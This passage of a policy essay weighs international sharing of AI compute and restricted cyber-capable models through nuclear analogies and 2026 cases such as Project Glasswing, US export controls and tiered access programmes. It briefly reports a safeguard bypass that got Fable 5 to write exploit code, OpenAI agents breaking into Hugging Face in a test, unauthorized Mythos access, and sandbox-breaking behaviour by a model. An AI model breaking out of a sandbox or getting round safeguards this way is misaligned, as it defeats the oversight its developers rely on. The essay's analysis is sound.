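Work on shared computing is more modest and has met fewer objections in principle. Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* records a workshop on whether an alliance could do for computing power what Gavi does for vaccines, which is to buy them for poorer countries with donors' money. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* covers India's public pool of AI chips and Maitri, a proposed platform for shared access.

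T20's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025) suggests that the G20, a group of large economies, set standard values for contributions of computing power, data and experts' time. Countries could then get credit whether they lent chips or engineers. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, but nobody has yet set up a worldwide pool of these resources.

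### A hypothetical pool of computing time

Suppose ten states each pledge 10 million chip-hours a year to an international body. The chips stay in the suppliers' data centres, and the body allocates time on them to projects in developing countries. In return, recipient governments agree to report large data centres and training runs on their territory and to admit auditors. The numbers are illustrative.

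The pool would equal about 11,400 chips running all year, or roughly half of Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. At $2 an hour it would be worth $200 million a year. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that:

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

Belfield gives the size of several training runs, which allows a comparison.

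| Use | Operations | Chip-hours | Share of one year's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model for a local language (assumed) | 7.2 × 10^18 × 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.005% |
| Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 14 million | 14% |
| A run at a common threshold for extra regulation | 10^26 | 69 million | 69% |
| The largest run that may be possible by 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 139 billion | About 1,400 years' worth |

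The pool could therefore support thousands of small projects, but it could not make any country a frontier developer. The uranium pledged in 1959 was similarly ample for research reactors but far too small for power stations. The pool's small size is probably an advantage, since the suppliers would be unlikely to agree to a larger one.

Small allocations are also easy to check. Even at full speed, 5,000 chip-hours can perform no more than

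5,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 1.8 × 10^22 operations

or less than one five-thousandth of the regulatory threshold. The body could thus rule out a frontier training run without looking at anyone's data. It could not rule out every misuse, because removing the protections from an existing open-weight model takes little computing. For that it would need to know its users and what they planned to do.

The IAEA's early stock of nuclear material went largely unused, partly because the agency offered short commitments and slow procedures while suppliers offered better terms directly. The proposed AI pool could repeat these mistakes.

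A six-month grant is enough to fine-tune a model, but a hospital that relies on the result must keep paying to run it. The body would have to commit computing time for several years, much as a nuclear power station needs more than one load of fuel. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of "safe and durable access" to computing, data, models and platforms. Suppliers could give such a guarantee more easily if they pledged an amount of computation rather than specific chips, which they will replace every few years.

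Slow approval would do more damage than it did with uranium because computing time, unlike uranium, cannot be stored. A supplier would be tempted to sell the time to someone else while the body considered an application. The body could approve small projects automatically after checking who the user is, and reserve detailed review for large ones. It could also sign one agreement with each supplier and each recipient country instead of two agreements for every project.

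The hardest problem is that suppliers may offer users better deals directly. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya that includes an innovation lab in Nairobi. A company can combine computing with training, finance and a data centre, as governments once combined reactors with cheap loans. The body could demand the suppliers' best commercial terms, like those Britain promised the IAEA in 1959, but it would struggle to match the whole package. It could compete by letting users choose among suppliers, since a direct deal may require them to stay with one company's cloud.

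Low demand should be less of a problem than it was in the 1960s, because a university can use computing time immediately, whereas a country had to build a reactor before it needed fuel. But some of the poorest countries would again lack the engineers and infrastructure to apply, so the pool would also need a budget for training and connections.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Uranium-235 is easy to define and its properties never change. AI has no comparable unit. Regulators use the amount of computing in a training run as a rough measure of danger, but better methods get more ability from the same computing. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations would take

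10^26 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

three years later, well below the old threshold. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many small sites. Governments could lower the threshold over time, but they would then have to watch many more companies. It is therefore more accurate to say that chips and hosted use are countable than that AI is.

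AI also lacks a clear equivalent of low-enriched uranium. A supplier can sell reactor fuel and withhold enrichment technology, but a general-purpose model that is good at biology may help both a vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with narrow applications for health, farming and public services, which carry less risk. Such applications are useful but leave out much of what makes general-purpose AI valuable.

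Another difference is that governments controlled the enriched uranium they pledged in 1959, whereas companies now own most of the chips and frontier models. This need not prevent an agreement, since WHO's influenza framework binds companies by contract. But an AI body would need to offer companies something they wanted as much as vaccine makers want virus samples. Governments could create that incentive by making export licences or public contracts conditional on taking part.

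Another difficulty is that the suppliers are the states with the most to give up. Many countries that joined the NPT might have built a bomb, but few developing countries could train a frontier model soon, so their promise not to do so is worth little today. They could still help by stopping chip smuggling, reporting large data centres and refusing to host companies that want to escape regulation elsewhere. But a bargain to limit the most dangerous training runs must also bind the United States and China, and shared computing for poorer countries would not persuade either to slow down.

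### Whether sharing would intensify a race

Countries and companies that race to build powerful AI may neglect safety. Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing could make such a race less intense by leaving the losers less badly off. But they also cite Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), who infer from a model of risky technology races that some sharing could intensify competition. A state that is behind may decide it has a realistic chance of winning once the leader shares technology with it.

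An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the lagging state and racing costs 20.

| Situation | Value of racing | Value of staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, 15% chance of winning | 0.15 × 100 − 20 = −5 | 0 | Stay out |
| Shared chips raise the chance to 30% | 0.30 × 100 − 20 = 10 | 0 | Race |
| The same chance, plus benefits worth 15 that end if the state races | 10 | 15 | Stay out |

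If the state received the benefits whether or not it raced, they would add 15 to both sides of the comparison and it would still race. Money, medical tools and hosted applications are therefore safer to offer a potential rival than chips or training methods, and the offer should depend on restraint that inspectors can verify.

Recipients must also believe the promise to share benefits. A state that wins the race to advanced AI may no longer need anyone's cooperation and could stop sharing. Sharing some benefits early would help, as would putting money in a fund that the leading state does not control. A supplier can cut off hosted access at once, which makes the condition easy to enforce but gives recipients more reason to doubt that the benefit will last.

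### Whether markets make sharing unnecessary

On one view, an agreement to share AI would add little to what trade provides. Companies already sell AI almost everywhere, prices have fallen quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model. Most people will never need to train their own model.

Dennis and colleagues take the argument seriously but note that access is still expensive for people in poorer countries. In January 2025, a month's moderate use of one leading model through its API cost about $18, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. These differences in affordability may shrink as prices fall, although the newest models will tend to cost more than older ones.

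The argument is strongest against subsidies for ordinary chatbots. It is weaker against subsidies for electricity, internet connections and local-language tools, because the customers who most need help have little to spend. It also leaves out the purpose of a conditional arrangement, which is to get countries to accept controls in exchange for access. If countries can buy everything they want without accepting controls, they have no reason to agree to such an arrangement.

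### Dependence and coercion

A foreign supplier gains considerable power over a country that builds its schools, hospitals and tax offices around the supplier's model. The supplier could later threaten to cut off access unless the country supports it on an unrelated issue. Dennis and colleagues also describe a subtler tactic, in which powerful states restrict a technology that would have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) links the problem to the rivalry between the United States and China, which strongly influences who gets access to AI.

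Locks on chips could make this worse. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. Even a system without such a flaw would let the licence issuer punish a country for reasons unrelated to safety.

The fuel bank in Kazakhstan suggests a partial answer. An international body could publish the conditions in advance, let its own officials decide whether a country met them, and give notice before ending a service. A country could also keep contracts with two suppliers. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) notes that many states are spending heavily on their own computing and models, which gives them another form of insurance but costs far more than sharing.

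Open weights give recipients the best protection against losing access because suppliers cannot recall them, which is also what worries suppliers most. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it during a diplomatic dispute.

### The safety case for open weights

Supporters of open weights also argue that restricting them makes the world less safe. Independent researchers can examine a model's inner workings only if they have the weights, and they may find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to publish. Restrictions also concentrate power in the few companies that keep their models closed.

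Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, made a related case to the Security Council. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports his view that attacks may increasingly come from closed systems while defenders rely on open tools that are cheap and protect privacy. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test two months earlier, and Delangue stressed that Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself.

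The incident shows that closed weights do not guarantee safety and that defenders need capable tools, but not that every model should be open. Defenders can often repair software within days, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, so wide access to a model that could help design a pathogen might favour the attacker. Trusted researchers could also study some dangerous models under supervision without everyone receiving a copy.

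*Beyond the Binary* proposes deciding case by case how openly to release AI models, with more openness for those that have passed rigorous risk assessments. It found no commonly adopted standard for making these decisions. Such a standard would suit benefit-sharing well, because most useful applications in poorer countries do not need the most dangerous capabilities. But publishing weights cannot be a reward for accepting controls, because countries that refuse the controls can download them too.

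## Who received access to restricted AI models in 2026

While researchers were designing conditional schemes, two American companies had to decide who could use AI models that are unusually good at hacking. These models find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker break into a machine or crash it. Defenders must find the same flaws to fix them, so the companies wanted to give defenders access without also helping attackers. The US government soon began to influence who qualified.

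### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

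Partners were to use the model only for defence, such as scanning their own code and open-source software. They used it over the internet and never held the weights. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, an average of about $2 million each if the first 50 or so partners used all of it. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent and $125 per million the model produced. Anthropic also expected partners to share what they learned with one another where they could.

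The White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a lack of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing capacity was "not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

On 2 June, after further work with the government, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

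Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times listed 15 of them, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. All but India are wealthy, and none is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Choosing partners by how many people rely on their software makes sense for security, but it favours countries with large technology companies.

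### OpenAI's programme and the European Commission

OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, alongside its existing programme for security teams (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a version with fewer built-in restrictions. A source told Axios that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

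Within days, OpenAI offered the model to the European Commission in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads the company's work with governments (Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026)). European companies, governments and cybersecurity authorities could also apply for access. Quartz reported that the Commission welcomed the offer because access would let it "follow deployment of the model very closely". The Commission's talks with Anthropic were less advanced.

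Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access within days because of a decision in Washington, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House.

### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. A small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, and the public received Fable 5, which has safeguards that block most hacking requests.

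Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both down worldwide. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order did not affect older models, so foreign partners could presumably continue to use Mythos Preview.

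The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models, including its own older ones and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A senior American official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

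Anthropic was testing its own product, but its results are specific and suggest that this bypass added little danger. The government could not have known that immediately, so a short suspension was defensible. Barring foreigners was a poor remedy, however, because an American could have used the same bypass.

The government eased the controls in two steps. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 named American institutions, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Semafor had also reported American concern that an earlier partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*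 (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the users.

On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations that the government had approved (Newsday). Anthropic's foreign partners did not regain access when the controls ended, and the company was still negotiating it for them.

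Anthropic also committed to give government officials early access to major new models, lend them staff and computing power for testing, and quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. It made no similar commitments to foreign governments.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and developers voluntarily give it new models to test before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. An American official said Washington wanted time to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI had already let it test GPT-6 Astra.

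The American reason has some force, since a model that can find flaws in government systems could help anyone who obtains it before those flaws are repaired. But the institute is an experienced tester in an allied government and might notice a danger that American officials miss. Chatham House had argued in July that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence needed in a shared crisis. Both governments could also have tested the models at the same time.

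British officials played down the request in public (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*) and lobbied against it. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the United States had reversed its position, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

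As a result of the reversal, the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Britain had bargaining power that few other countries have, because its institute is the best-funded government body of its kind and developers benefit from its tests.

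### Sharing results instead of the model

In August, Anthropic began offering customers the output of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model themselves. Customers of the company's scanning service submit code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask the model to write an attack. Security companies would build similar products.

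Offering this service is similar to supplying reactor fuel without the enrichment plant, but it separates the benefit from the danger less completely, because attackers can also use a description of a flaw to find it. Customers are meant to submit only code they own, but a dishonest customer might submit open-source software that other people use.

On 6 October Anthropic also widened direct access, dividing it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

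| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
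| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Existing Glasswing partners moved to the highest tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 for every million tokens a customer sends and $40 for every million the model produces, 68% less than for Mythos Preview. For many organisations, price is now probably less of an obstacle than passing the checks. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a passport and a paid subscription, but a company's in-house red team needs evidence such as a recognised security certificate and professional qualifications.

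### The November rule on advanced chips

A government that cannot get a foreign model may want to train its own, which requires advanced chips or rented time on them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts both. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide substantial computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries on an American restricted list.

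The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

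Training GPT-4 would take about 14 million chip-hours on the assumptions used for the hypothetical computing pool. With 760 chips, that is

14,000,000 / 760 ≈ 18,400 hours, or about two years

The rule allows ordinary business use and makes frontier training impractical below the threshold. A company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together, but officials would have to discover the link.

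The control also continues after delivery, so a data centre that later starts providing this much computing power to restricted companies needs authorisation even for chips it already has. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to get licences (Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026)). This resembles safeguards on nuclear material, but the checks rely mainly on companies' records instead of international inspectors.

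The rule also extends licence requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the United States sees a higher risk of diversion. Some companies with American ties are exempt. The United Arab Emirates faces a licence requirement too, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

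The UAE has sought a place in American AI by hosting data centres, and the exception lets its approved companies continue, but Washington can still decide which companies to approve. The UAE was not on the reported list of Glasswing countries, so hosting data centres does not appear to have brought it early access to Mythos.

The new rule formally ended earlier export controls on some model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce. Washington can still restrict a particular model by order, as it did in June, but developers and allies are less able to predict when it will.

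### How the arrangements answer the five questions

The table separates "who decides" from "who holds it" because an AI developer can hold a model while a government decides who may use it.

| Question | Restricted models | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The developer or a cloud company | The data centre that buys the chips |
| Who decides on access? | The developer, sometimes under orders or requests from the US government | The US Commerce Department |
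| Which states qualify? | Anthropic's terms list no eligible countries; the US government can exclude foreigners | It depends on the destination and the home country of the data centre's customers |
| What checks apply? | The user's identity, security and type of work, with monitoring of use | Licence review and records of customers' ownership |
| What recourse follows a refusal? | An applicant can apply to Anthropic again after seven days; a state can only lobby or look elsewhere | An exporter or data centre can seek a licence; the state where it operates has no separate appeal |

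None of these programmes requires a recipient government to limit its own AI development, report large training runs or admit inspectors. Their conditions apply to the organisation using the model, so they may stop a customer from misusing Mythos but do nothing to control dangerous AI work elsewhere in the same country. In this respect the programmes are more like Eisenhower's first proposal, which contained little about checking recipients' other activities, than like the NPT.

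The lack of recourse is more serious with a hosted model than with reactor fuel, because a reactor can run for months on the fuel already inside it. A state also cannot stockpile a hosted model, since that would mean holding the weights. It can arrange access to models from two developers, as the EU tried to do, but this gives little protection if both developers are American and the US government restricts both models.

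Anthropic accepts that the US government should be able to block unsafe models, but it has criticised how the government makes these decisions and wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. Such a process would help American companies, though US allies would still have no right to be heard unless the law gave them one.

### Helping defenders and risking leaks

The case for wider access is that attackers will soon have similar models anyway. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need advanced defensive tools.

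Early results support this case. Some participants reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, which would previously have taken a larger team several months. But Anthropic has not published how serious the 129,000 flaws were or how many the participants repaired. It expects confirming and repairing flaws to become the bottleneck, so an organisation with few engineers may gain little from finding more of them.

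Countries without access also benefit when partners repair widely used software. A fix to Linux protects a server in Nairobi as well as one in New York, once the operator installs it. But partners are unlikely to check a tax system that only one government uses, which is a good reason to admit foreign public agencies as well as large software companies.

The case against wider access is that each new user creates another route for unauthorized access. A few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They were still using it two weeks later, though reportedly not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems.

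If each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance a year of letting in an outsider, the risk that at least one will do so grows with the number of organisations.

| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99% |

The 0.5% is an assumption, but with any similar figure a large programme must expect breaches and be able to detect them quickly. A breach of this kind is less serious than theft of the weights because the developer can end the intruder's access, although the intruder will still know about any flaws they have already found.

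The risk of leaks justifies strict limits on direct access with few safeguards, such as the cap of 25 users in Anthropic's highest tier. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a scanning service that returns only repairs. It also does not justify judging trustworthiness by nationality, since a well-run agency in Canberra may protect its account better than a careless supplier in California.

### Allies and countries outside the programmes

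Officials from Europe and other US allies told Semafor that they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. The US government says its actions protect both security and American leadership in AI. Chatham House describes US policy as volatile and notes that the government prefers bilateral partnerships to inclusive multilateral decisions.

Some American politicians want a more predictable arrangement for close allies. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the US government should not have withheld Mythos from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe of the organisation Good Ancestors welcomed priority access for Australia but understood why the United States was careful with such powerful tools.

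Giving a few allies priority access would reduce their uncertainty but widen the gap between them and other countries. In June, the G7 discussed a similar scheme for "trusted partners", which Chatham House expected to increase fears of a divide in cybersecurity. Countries outside such a group can still use public models such as Fable, and their security teams can apply for verified access. Some of these countries prefer Chinese open models, which they can run on their own computers without the US government's permission.
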